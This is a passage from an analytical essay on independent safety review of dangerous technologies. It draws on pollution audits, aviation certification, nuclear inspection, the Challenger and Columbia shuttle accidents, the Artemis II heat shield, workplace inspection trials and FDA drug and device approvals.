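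The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this change itself helped. The changes also support one another. Without re-checks, for example, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept money from the factory for a good report. The reform cost about $1,300 per factory, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated its benefits at $7,300. They measured results over only two years, and they warn that the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

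This is strong evidence that letting a company choose and pay its auditor can badly distort the results, even where the penalties for cheating are severe. Random assignment and central payment would be fairly easy to copy in safety reviews, at least where there are enough qualified reviewers. Developers could fund the reviews through fees. The NRC already recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, and those companies do not choose their reviewers. The Gujarat trial did not test funding through fees, however, because its central pool came from money raised for the study.

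Re-checking reviewers' work and paying them for accuracy would be harder in safety reviews than in pollution audits. A second team can check a pollution reading by returning to the same chimney ten days later, but nobody can measure a one-in-a-million chance of an accident. A regulator could have a second team repeat part of a safety analysis, but agreement between the two teams would be weaker evidence of accuracy than a matching pollution reading.

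### Whether outsiders can know enough

The main objection to independent reviewers is that they lack inside knowledge, and the FAA's staffing gives that objection some support. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 people, 24 of them engineers. Each Boeing aircraft programme had two FAA technical staff, and some were new engineers with limited experience judging whether an aircraft is safe to fly. The international review questioned whether the office had enough expertise even for the work it had not delegated.

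At Boeing, people with inside knowledge raised the right questions about MCAS but lacked the freedom or the duty to take them to the regulator. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found that randomly assigned auditors were more accurate than auditors chosen by the factories. But measuring emissions is a standard job, and learning how a new aircraft works takes much longer. For complex work such as auditing a company's accounts, they suggest assignments of more than a year.

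Reviewers can also learn by working at the site. The NRC stations its own employees, called resident inspectors, at every operating nuclear power plant. They can enter most areas without notice. They must move to another site after at most seven years so that they do not grow too close to the plant's staff.

Inspectors stationed at a site can still fail to understand what they see. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick. The damage had developed over several years, and NRC inspectors at the plant had seen signs of the leak without recognising how serious it was. In 1992 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board had found that the Department of Energy had no rules for selecting or training its own on-site representatives, and that their qualifications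 varied widely even within one site.

Staff exchanges can bring in more current expertise. INPO's borrowed staff have recently run plants like the ones they review. A regulator that borrowed staff from the company under review would recreate Boeing's conflict of interest, but it could borrow them from another company. The Drell panel's plan to have rival weapons laboratories examine each other's warheads relied on the same idea.

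Exchanges are easier in industries where companies don't compete directly. When American utilities founded INPO, most sold electricity in separate regions, so they lost little by showing one another how they ran their plants. Companies that compete directly have more secrets to protect, and their staff may gain from delaying a rival's product. A regulator in such an industry may have to hire experienced people permanently, restrict them from returning to the companies they reviewed, and pay them enough to make up for the restriction.

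## Testing the case and reaching a verdict

Reviewers who receive a safety case have to find what the developer missed. They can read the argument critically, repeat the calculations, test the hardware or software, attack the design as a red team, or interview staff, but none of these methods finds every kind of flaw.

The physicist Richard Feynman used several of them on NASA's space shuttle in 1986, when he sat on the presidential commission investigating the Challenger accident. The shuttle had broken up 73 seconds after launch that January, killing its crew of seven. Feynman's appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (Feynman, 1986), relies largely on records and people that a reviewer could have consulted before the launch.

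### Methods of examination

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters, and on several earlier flights hot gas had eroded them. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when someone cut it a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman could see from reading this argument that it was wrong, because the designers had never meant the rings to erode. If a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. A reviewer who reads critically can often catch a bad inference like this one, but is much less likely to catch a false measurement or a hazard that the document never mentions.

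Repeating a calculation is most useful when the reviewer starts from different data. A range safety officer, whose job was to protect people on the ground from stray rockets, found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design and that great care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. NASA's managers were using 1 in 100,000 for the whole shuttle. Rerunning the developer's own model reveals less. NASA had fitted its formula for O-ring erosion to widely scattered data, so erosion twice as deep as predicted was quite possible. A reviewer who ran the formula again would have confirmed only that the arithmetic was right.

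Tests can reveal failures that nobody predicted, but only under the conditions tested. Before the uncrewed Artemis I flight around the Moon in 2022, engineers tested the heat shield of the Orion capsule at much higher heating rates than it would experience in flight. NASA later found that the strong heating in these tests made the shield's surface porous, which let gas escape. In the gentler heat of the real re-entry, gas built up inside the material and cracked it.

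As with nuclear warheads, nobody can run enough tests to confirm that software has a very low failure rate. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that this is true even of fault-tolerant software, which can keep working when part of it fails.

The shuttle's flight software had something close to a permanent red team, a separate group that took an adversarial attitude to the programmers and tested their work as a customer receiving the finished product would. Feynman admired this system and noted that the group had found unexpected errors at that late stage only about six times. A red team can still miss an attack that it lacks the time, access or imagination to try, so its failure to break a system is reassuring only if it made a serious attempt.

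Interviews bring out knowledge that never reached the official documents, if reviewers talk to the right people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a second shuttle that year, describes how NASA's first briefings presented a cautious organisation in which any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble. The board found instead that safety staff often accepted critical risks without analysis to support them. Interviews with senior managers alone would have missed this. Interviews also cannot reveal a danger that nobody has noticed.

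### Reviewers with the same blind spots

A second reviewer should catch some of what the first one missed. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of flaws. If they do so independently, the share that both miss is:

0.30 × 0.30 = 9%

Now suppose 20% of flaws are invisible to both reviewers, perhaps because they trained in the same field. Each also misses 12.5% of the other flaws, which adds 10% and brings each reviewer's total back to 30%. The share that both miss is then:

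0.20 + (0.80 × 0.125 × 0.125) ≈ 21%

The second reviewer reduces missed flaws by less than a third, whereas the first calculation gave a reduction of more than two-thirds. A third reviewer with the same blind spot would lower the share of flaws missed only to about 20%.

A reviewer with a different background would help much more, even if they were no more skilled. If each reviewer is still blind to 20% of flaws, but only 5% of flaws are invisible to both, the pair misses about 10% of all flaws.

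These percentages are invented, but Knight and Leveson found the same kind of problem in a software experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs every version and takes the majority answer. The method depends on the programmers making different mistakes.

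Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. After each program had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

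Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst failed in less than 1% of tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened in about 126 tests, given their individual failure rates. In two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer worked with limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, so shared teaching does not fully explain them. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with the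 others.

Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Ordinary testing may also remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, independent reviewers face a similar difficulty, because the developer has already fixed the obvious flaws.

The evidence for safety reviews is indirect. The experiment used one small problem, most of the students had less than a year of professional experience, and writing a program is a different task from reviewing one. Some supporters of N-version programming also criticized the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says that critics misdescribed the work, which had concluded only that the usual calculation could exaggerate the benefit of extra versions, not that extra versions were useless.

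Cost used to limit the method to a few safety-critical systems. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people are experimenting with the method again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Versions written by the same model may well share more mistakes than versions written by different people.

Disagreement between separate versions can also serve as a warning. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by more than a set amount. The crew can still land safely without it. A review can similarly treat serious disagreement between reviewers as a reason to delay deployment. This does not protect against a mistake that all the reviewers make.

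### Kinds of verdict

Reviewers can approve a system, approve it with conditions, ask for a delay, or reject it. Conditions suit a system that is safe enough only for some uses, such as flights in warm weather. A delay gives the developer time to supply missing evidence. Rejection makes sense when more evidence would be unlikely to help because the design is at fault.

A condition is weak if the developer can waive it. After finding serious O-ring damage in 1985, NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone had resolved the problem or justified going ahead. The booster manager then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last one. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, found that the senior officials responsible for the launch knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. A waiver that expired after one or two flights,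 and that only someone outside the booster project could renew, would have brought the problem to those officials' attention.

The force of a verdict depends on the reviewer's powers. An adviser who says no can delay a launch only by persuading the person in charge. A reviewer who can block the launch does not have to persuade anyone, but will be blamed for the delay and may become reluctant to use the power. People can easily see what is lost when a safe launch is blocked, but they may never find out that blocking a launch prevented a disaster.

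Recorded dissent is a useful safeguard under either arrangement. A reviewer who disagrees writes down which failure they fear and why, and the official who overrules them has to respond. Later reviewers can then check who was right. According to Motherboard, Feynman threatened to resign from the commission unless it included his critique. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board instead decided in advance that members could write minority reports.

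### Estimates of the shuttle's risk

Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

Estimates for the shuttle's main engines also varied widely.

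| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The manufacturer's engineers were far more confident than NASA's, and the independent engineer was the most worried, so being an engineer was evidently not enough to make someone cautious. In a later memoir, Feynman described asking a manager and three engineers at Marshall to write their estimates on separate pieces of paper. This is a good way to run an interview because nobody can adjust their answer to match the boss's.

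The shuttle flew 135 times before NASA retired it in 2011, and two of those flights, about 1 in 68, ended in disaster. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 fits the record well.

Feynman also found that NASA's standards had loosened as problems appeared. For the engines, NASA had started from the civil aviation regulator's rule that two samples had to run without failure for twice the certified time. The regulator counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When cracks appeared in one pump's blades, NASA limited their use to the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, although inspectors had already found cracks at that running time. Officials then argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, a definition under which no engine had ever failed. A reviewer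 who checked the blades only against the latest rule would have passed them, so reviewers need to see how a standard has changed as well as what it is now.

### The night before Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, forecasters expected the temperature at the Florida launch site to fall well below freezing. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold O-rings would be too stiff to seal the joints in time. On the coldest earlier launch, when the rings were at about 12°C, more hot gas had leaked past them than ever before. In a conference call with NASA, Thiokol's head of engineering recommended against launching if the rings were colder than that.

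NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, objected that there had never been such a temperature limit and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers left the call to talk among themselves. One told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. He changed his mind, and four managers agreed to recommend a launch without giving a vote to the engineers who still objected.

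A contractor normally had the burden of proving that its equipment was ready to fly, but that night, one of the engineers told the Rogers Commission, they had to prove beyond doubt that it was not. They could not, partly because gas had also leaked on a launch at about 24°C.

Their analysis had a gap that a second analyst might have found. The discussion focused on the flights with O-ring damage, which had taken place in both cold and warm weather. The commission later looked at all the flights, including those without damage. Rings had been damaged on all four flights with joints at 17°C or below, but on only three of the 20 flights with warmer joints.

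Even with this comparison, nobody could have predicted exactly what would happen the next morning, when the air temperature was about 2°C. NASA had never launched in such cold. Under the normal burden of proof, that would have been enough reason to wait for a warmer day.

Safety officials were supposed to provide an independent check, but nobody had thought to invite one to the call. The officials with the final say over the launch never heard that Thiokol had first recommended against it, or that its engineers still objected.

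NASA was also under pressure to fly more often. It had published a goal of 24 shuttle flights a year by 1990, which it was already struggling to approach, and it had postponed this flight several times. A fixed date changes which evidence people ask for, because a test that takes a month cannot inform a decision due by morning. The pressure does not prove that the managers knowingly traded safety for speed.

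### Columbia and the technical authority

The Rogers Commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across NASA. The agency created a headquarters office in 1986, but most of the money for safety staff at its field centres still came from the programmes they checked. Congress's auditors criticised this funding arrangement in 1990. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA had still not fixed it in 2003.

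Outside reviewers did not always help. In the mid-1990s NASA handed much of the shuttle's operation to a single contractor. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a committee Congress set up after the 1967 Apollo fire, reviewed the change in 1996 and found that it had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another team reported that NASA was using past success to justify greater risk and that its safety staff were not independent enough. The panel may have been right about what it could see in 1996, when the contract had only just begun. Approval of a reorganisation at such an early stage should expire once there is experience to judge it by.

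On 16 January 2003, 81.7 seconds after Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to treat it mainly as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for images of the wing from military telescopes or satellites, but managers did not pursue the requests. The engineers had to rely on a model based on impacts by pieces hundreds of times smaller than the one that hit Columbia.

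As in 1986, the engineers had to prove the danger, but this time they lacked the pictures that might have proved it. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. Investigators later fired foam at a wing panel and knocked a large hole in it. Scott Hubbard, the board member who oversaw these tests, summed up the result in *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* as "the foam did it". NASA could have run a similar test years earlier but had no strong reason to while it regarded foam strikes as harmless.

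The date of a later flight was also a concern, because a long investigation of foam strikes could have delayed it. NASA had promised to finish the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers had received a screensaver that counted down to that day.

The board recommended an independent technical authority to control the shuttle's technical requirements and every waiver of them. The authority would also decide which events counted as anomalies and check whether each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. In 2002, a task force had proposed a related system in which an independent safety office would hold one of three "keys" needed to certify a flight. The board thought this system imperfect, but agreed that an independent office should be able to stop preparations for a launch.

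Fifteen of the board's 29 recommendations had to be in place before the shuttle flew again. Warwick quotes the board's view that the shuttle could not safely fly "for more than a few years based solely on renewed post-accident vigilance". The board therefore recommended that NASA recertify the whole vehicle before operating it beyond 2010, which in effect put a time limit on the approval to fly.

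The new arrangements faced a difficult test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both went on record as "no go" for the second flight after the accident. They were concerned that foam might still break off one part of the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. The two officials chose not to appeal, because the crew of a damaged shuttle could shelter in the space station and wait for rescue. The flight returned safely in July.

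This was a clear improvement on 1986. The objection reached the administrator, and everyone knew which failure the two officials feared. But they could not block the launch against the administrator's wishes. The safe return does not show that they were wrong, because even a flight with a 1 in 20 risk of disaster would usually return safely.

### The Artemis II heat shield

After Artemis I, engineers found that the heat shield had lost charred material in more than 100 places. NASA's inspector general warned that a repeat "could lead to the loss of the vehicle or crew", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *NASA's Orion Capsule Heat Shield Wore Away in More Than 100 Places*. The next flight, Artemis II, was to carry four astronauts around the Moon, and its heat shield was already attached to the capsule.

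In April 2024 NASA appointed an independent team to review its investigation. Paul Hill, a former shuttle flight director and a member of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, led the team. He gave it plenty of relevant experience, but he had spent much of his career at NASA. After three months the team agreed with NASA that trapped gas had caused the damage.

NASA decided in December 2024 to keep the heat shield and change Orion's route home. The capsule would come down more steeply, which meant slightly stronger heating for a couple of minutes but less time in the conditions that had trapped the gas. Berger (2026), in *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?*, reports that the main period of heating would fall from 14 minutes to eight. NASA considered making early use of the more porous shield planned for Artemis III, but the two capsules differed too much for an easy swap. NASA could also have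 flown another uncrewed mission. Either option would have delayed a programme that was already years late.

Hill said that two team members had at first opposed flying the shield as built. In *After critics decry Orion heat shield decision*, he describes the team arguing "sentence by sentence" until everyone agreed. NASA heavily redacted the report it released, so the public could not see what had changed the two members' minds. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut and materials expert who sat in on the meetings, still had unanswered questions afterward. Outsiders would have learned more from a short published dissent or a list of open questions than they did from a unanimous verdict.

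NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, invited Olivas and another critic to meet with the engineers in January 2026, when the launch might be only four weeks away. Isaacman said at the start that he accepted the decision to fly. The meeting could therefore test the argument but was unlikely to change the decision.

The engineers described "what if we're wrong" tests, in which they had stripped away the heat shield material and exposed the structure underneath to intense heat for between 10 seconds and 10 minutes. They concluded that even if large pieces of the shield came off, the capsule would hold together and the crew would survive. This second line of argument was valuable because it did not depend on the new route preventing the damage. It addressed the risk of disaster if the main safety argument is wrong, which is usually the hardest figure to estimate.

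Olivas left the meeting satisfied and said he would now fly on Orion. The other critic, the former astronaut Charles Camarda, still objected. Berger thought Camarda had softened, but Camarda denies it in Zimmerman's *Former astronaut once again blasts NASA decision to fly Artemis-2 manned*. Camarda argued that NASA did not fully understand the cracking and compared the flight to "playing Russian roulette", according to Fortune (2026). Feynman had used the same comparison for the O-rings.

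Ed Pope, a heat shield engineer, put the chance of the shield failing at between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50 in Scientific American's *NASA's Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*. The astronauts' safe return in April 2026 is only weak evidence against his estimate, because it implied an 80% to 98% chance of success.

The condition of the shield is much better evidence. In *SLS Raumschiff ORION Update-74*, Hill reports that charred material had come off in about nine places, compared with more than 100 on Artemis I. NASA had predicted that the new route would greatly reduce the damage, and it did. In October, NASA (2026) announced that further analysis had confirmed the shield performed as expected.

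The engineers and Hill's team therefore seem to have been right about the cause and the remedy. The result cannot show whether NASA should have tested the new route without a crew first. An uncrewed flight would have produced the same evidence without putting four people at risk, but it would have meant a long delay.

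## What studies show about the effect of outside review

One safe flight is weak evidence that a review worked, and a catastrophe that a review prevents leaves no record. Comparing many cases that had a review with many that did not gives better evidence, but there are too few catastrophes for this. The American accident record shows about 30 core-damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years. If an outside review halved that rate, researchers would need roughly 160,000 reactor-years with the review and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total of 320,000 is about twenty times the 15,400 reactor-years used to calculate one of the worldwide accident rates.

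Nuclear power also has no unreviewed group for comparison, because both the NRC and the industry's own reviewers inspect every operating American plant. Common-cause failures at these plants have fallen steeply since about 2000, but operators also learn from their own plants' failures, so the decline cannot show how much the reviewers contributed.

The best measured evidence therefore concerns more common harms, such as injuries at work, the side effects of drugs and faulty medical devices.

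### Random workplace inspections

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts inspect workplaces for hazards. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine 2012) explains why it is hard to tell whether the inspections work. Inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident or a complaint, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others. Injuries also usually fall after an unusually bad year, even without an inspection, so an inspection can appear to work when it had no effect. And inspectors make employers keep fuller records, so recorded injuries can rise even when an inspection has made the workplace safer.

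Voluntary schemes have a different bias. OSHA reports that members of its voluntary safety programme have far fewer injuries than their industries' averages, but a workplace must have a below-average injury rate to join and stay in.

Choosing workplaces at random avoids most of these problems, as it did in the Gujarat trial of pollution auditors. From 1996 to 2006, California's safety agency inspected some firms in dangerous industries at random. Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these firms with 409 uninspected firms from the same industries and regions. They measured injuries using insurance claims, which should not be affected by inspections the way employers' own records are.

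The inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries afterwards, and the cost of their claims fell by 26%. The improvement seemed to last for at least five years, the longest period studied.

The agency chose the inspected firms at random, but the researchers had to choose the comparison firms themselves because they did not have the full list the agency had drawn from. The Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, an assessment of the study, therefore rates the study's evidence of cause and effect as only "moderate". Injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, which makes the comparison more credible.

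A later study of federal inspections had a properly random comparison group. Each year OSHA listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates, and most local offices could not visit all of those on their lists, so software chose at random which to inspect. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that over five years each inspection prevented 2.4 injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, a 9% reduction.

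That estimate corrects for the fact that inspectors never reached some of the chosen workplaces and later visited some that the software had not chosen. After four years they had inspected 78% of the chosen workplaces and 28% of the others, according to the online appendix by Johnson and colleagues. Being chosen lowered serious injuries by only about 3.5%, and the effect of an actual inspection has to be calculated from that smaller effect.

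The study's funder, Arnold Ventures, was more cautious. Its *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* relies on the analysis the researchers had committed to in advance, which covered four years instead of five. In that analysis, being chosen for inspection lowered serious injuries by 3%, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if inspections did nothing. Arnold Ventures estimated that each inspection prevented 0.8 injuries, without correcting for the later visits to the comparison group.

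In a separate trial, Peto, Hoesly and colleagues (*Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program*, 2016) found no statistically significant effects, but they warned that this did not mean there were none. The trial covered 2,520 worksites, according to the Department of Labor, which commissioned the work. This is about a fifth of the number in the study by Johnson and colleagues, so the trial could easily have missed an effect of a few percent. On all this evidence, an inspection probably prevents between a few percent and a tenth of a workplace's injuries.

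### Choosing where to inspect

OSHA and the states are responsible for about 8 million workplaces and can visit less than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would help most. OSHA could have done nearly as well by choosing the workplaces where it expected the most injuries.

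OSHA had ranked workplaces by their injury rate in a single earlier year. One year's rate can be high by chance, and a high rate at a small workplace may mean only a few injuries. The researchers' predictions also used several years of injury records, the hours people worked and the industry's record. A reviewer with limited time can therefore gain a great deal by choosing cases better, even if the reviews themselves don't improve.

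Johnson and colleagues also tested whether the threat of inspection alone reduced injuries. Workplaces just above the cutoff for OSHA's main list were 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it. Yet among workplaces that OSHA did not select, those above the cutoff had no fewer injuries the following year.

This is weak evidence that the prospect of a review has no effect on safety. OSHA did not tell workplaces they were on the list until an inspector arrived unannounced, and the cutoff usually changed from year to year, so employers had little reason to react. By contrast, a developer who has to pass a review before deployment knows it is coming.

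### New drugs after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews every new drug before companies may sell it, so researchers cannot compare reviewed drugs with unreviewed ones. But they can count the problems found later. Downing and colleagues followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics* reports that 32% of them had a new safety problem after approval. There were 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent warning on an American drug label), 59 safety announcements and three withdrawals. The first problem typically emerged 4.2 years after approval.

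Most of the main trials behind these approvals had fewer than 1,000 patients and followed them for six months or less, according to MDedge's *Postmarket safety events common*. If a drug seriously harms 1 patient in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that a trial giving it to 1,000 people will include no case of that harm. Harm that takes a year to develop will not appear in a six-month trial of any size. A careful reviewer could do little about either problem except ask for larger and longer trials.

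The 32% does not measure how often the FDA's review failed. Companies withdrew only three of the drugs, and a new warning often means that doctors should use a drug differently, not that the FDA should have rejected it. Closer monitoring after approval also raises the figure by uncovering more problems.

The share of drugs found to have safety problems also depends heavily on what counts as a problem. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, published in 2026, covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on less complete evidence, from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 69% of them, but most of these actions were additions to the ordinary warnings on the label. At most 12 of the drugs, or 23%, had the kinds of problem that Downing and colleagues counted.

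Over the past decade the FDA has relied more on evidence that companies gather after approval, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. This gives patients new drugs sooner, and it is reasonable if the first people harmed are few and doctors notice the harm in time to protect other patients.

### Approvals close to a deadline

Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees towards the FDA's reviews, and the FDA commits to deciding most cases by a deadline. The deadline is six months for drugs that promise a major improvement. For other drugs it was 12 months at first and 10 months from 1997.

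In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were much more likely to have serious problems later. The FDA disputed this, and Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that agency officials could not reproduce the numbers. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* quotes Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug evaluation, as saying that the "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready".

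Carpenter admitted that the study had missed four or five boxed warnings, but said that the FDA's records had missed others. The original figures were 14% for drugs approved near a deadline and 3% for the rest. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226. The gap remained, but it rests on about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few missing warnings mattered.

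Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, analysed 337 drugs. Those approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Before the law, the FDA showed no tendency to approve drugs at six, 10 or 12 months, but afterwards approvals bunched at the deadlines. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the rush cuts short the last stage of a review, when officials settle the label and the plans for managing known risks.

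In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli take the FDA's side and argue that the 2012 analysis contained errors and ignored other differences between the drugs. When they corrected the errors and accounted for those differences, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli, who was an FDA economist, had also argued against the 2008 study.

Difficult cases may explain part of the link. A drug with worrying results takes longer to review, so it is more likely both to reach the deadline and to cause safety problems later. Downing and colleagues found some support for this. Drugs approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety problems, but drugs approved in under 200 days had fewer problems than average. Fast review was evidently not harmful in itself, perhaps because the fastest cases were the easiest. Their study included some of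 the same drugs as Carpenter's, so the two results are only partly independent.

Informal deadlines provide better evidence. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found that drug approvals surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays, and that drugs approved at those times are associated with more hospital admissions and deaths. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, they found that 18.6% of approvals came in December, more than twice an even monthly share.

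There is no obvious reason for difficult cases to finish in December, unless companies time their applications that way, so deadlines probably do make reviews somewhat worse. The size of the effect is still disputed. Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators either spread approvals more evenly or review some of the drugs approved in busy periods again before making the approval final.

### Lighter and heavier review of medical devices

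The FDA reviews medical devices in two main ways. For a moderate-risk device, such as a powered wheelchair, the maker usually has to show only that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For a high-risk device, such as an implanted pacemaker, the maker generally has to show in a clinical trial that it is safe and effective.

Nearly all devices come through the lighter route, so it would account for most recalls even if its devices were safer than others. Several researchers have nonetheless blamed it for unsafe devices. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* describes a study of the 113 most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009, in which 71% of the devices had come through that route.

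*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) covered all the devices that reached the market from 2008 to 2017, including those never recalled, and followed them until the end of 2019.

| | Lighter review | Heavier review |
|---|---|---|
| Devices reaching the market | 28,246 | 310 |
| Devices recalled | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Devices with a recall in the most serious class | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |

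After adjusting for time on the market, devices that went through the more extensive review were 2.7 times as likely to be recalled and 7.3 times as likely to have a recall in the most serious class.

The FDA sends the riskiest devices to the heavier review and often watches them more closely afterwards. Both lead to more recalls, so the higher recall rates for these devices don't show that clinical trials make devices dangerous. The lower rates for lightly reviewed devices are equally poor evidence that light review is enough. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found that 6.2% of 3,194 lightly reviewed devices had been recalled, and that 11 of the recalls were in the most serious class. That could mean that the FDA sorts devices well, but it doesn't show what a heavier review would have caught.

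A fair test would compare similar devices that went through different reviews. There may be enough cases for one, because the FDA cleared 228 submissions for high-risk devices through its lighter review from 2003 to 2007. Researchers would still need to know why those devices did not go through the heavier review.

### What review costs

A federal workplace inspection cost OSHA about $3,400 in the years Arnold Ventures describes. Johnson and colleagues estimate that one serious injury costs society about $54,000. An inspection that prevented 0.8 injuries would save about $43,000, and one that prevented 2.4 would save about $128,000. These figures leave out what employers spent fixing the hazards.

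The California researchers looked for that cost indirectly and found no significant effect on jobs, pay, sales or survival. Their estimates for jobs were fairly precise and make a loss of more than about 0.5% unlikely. Their estimates for sales were much less precise, ranging from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%, so inspections could have substantially reduced some firms' sales without the study detecting it.

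Reviewing a new technology takes money, but the main drawback is that people have to wait longer for it. In 2008, the FDA was spending about $680 million a year on new drug reviews. The median review took 311 days for the drugs that Downing and colleagues followed, according to Healio (2017). Carpenter and colleagues accept that the FDA's review deadlines may still have done more good than harm, if they sped up decisions enough to outweigh the safety problems. For medical devices, *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices* notes that the FDA has up to 180 days for a more demanding review but generally takes longer, and the maker has to gather the evidence before that.

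Suppose a new product would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and a review delays it by six months. The delay would lead to about 500 deaths, so the review is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 500 deaths on average. A 1 in 10 chance of catching a fault that would kill 10,000 people would be enough. If the fault could kill a billion people, the review would need to lower its probability by only 1 in 2 million.

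Reviewing catastrophic risks is harder to justify than this arithmetic makes it seem, because no study could confirm such a small reduction. Anyone who simply assumed the reduction could use the same arithmetic to defend almost any delay.

### From common harms to rare catastrophes

The 9% fall in workplace injuries is a poor guide to how much a review would reduce the risk from a reactor or a nuclear weapon. Workplace inspectors look for known hazards and check for violations of written rules, whereas a catastrophe usually requires several safeguards to fail together, perhaps in a way nobody has described. Reviewers can do well against common harms and still miss a rare one. The aviation regulator had a very good safety record when it approved the 737 MAX.

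The effect on catastrophic risk could also be much larger than 9%. Taking the SRAM-A missiles off alert, for example, may have done more for safety than hundreds of minor corrections. Most reviews of a dangerous technology probably change its risk very little, while a few change it a great deal. The average effect would depend heavily on those few, and a study of ordinary size could easily include none of them.

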